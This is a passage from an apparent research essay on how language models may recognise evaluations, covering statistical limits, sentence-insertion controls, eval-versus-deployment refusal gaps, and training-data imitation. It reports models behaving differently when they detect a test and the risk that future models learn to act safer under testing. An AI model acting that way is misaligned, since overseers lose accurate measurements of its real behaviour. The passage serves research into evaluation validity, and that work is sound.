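More runs shrink only the second term. With 55 prompts whose effects have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval extends at least 8 points in each direction, however many runs there are. Zhuang and Aranguri graded nearly 27,000 responses from the unsteered model, but the interval for their 32-point gap was still more than 20 points wide. The same limit applies to the number of models, and eight is a small sample if the label is supposed to cover language models in general.

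A sentence inserted into a model's text may not resemble anything the model would have written at that point, so its effect may differ from that of a natural sentence. Knecht and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences as a control, which shows how much the interruption itself matters. A positive control, such as inserting "I should refuse this", would be just as easy to add and ought to increase refusals.

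The larger difference is that a model may react to being measured. In the studies of electromagnetic hypersensitivity, volunteers couldn't tell when the field was on. Blinding a model is harder, because test prompts often look different from ordinary ones. Aranguri's score, computed from a single response, distinguished Kimi K2.5's evaluation prompts from real users' prompts with an AUC of 0.79. Jonnalagadda found that six models' refusal rates were 7.5 to 13 points higher on prompts written for evaluations than on prompts from deployment, although the two sets also differed in content.

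*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model that detects a test may try harder to pass it, but may also comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Awareness of a test may therefore make a model look safer or less safe. Researchers who blame a null result on this awareness need to work out the direction of the bias, as Kundi required of epidemiologists.

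Evidence about models also goes out of date quickly because the models change. Mentions of testing roughly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. According to *Tracing eval awareness*, models may also mention testing partly through imitation. In the data used to train the OLMo models, 21% of DeepSeek-R1's example responses to safety prompts mentioned testing. A model trained on such examples may learn to mention testing without learning to behave differently when tested.

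Research on test gaming may also change later models, because developers train them on public text, which now includes many discussions of models that recognise tests and behave better during them. Knecht and colleagues warn that future models could learn this connection from those discussions, even if current models mostly lack it. But researchers can repeat the experiments on each new version with little effort.
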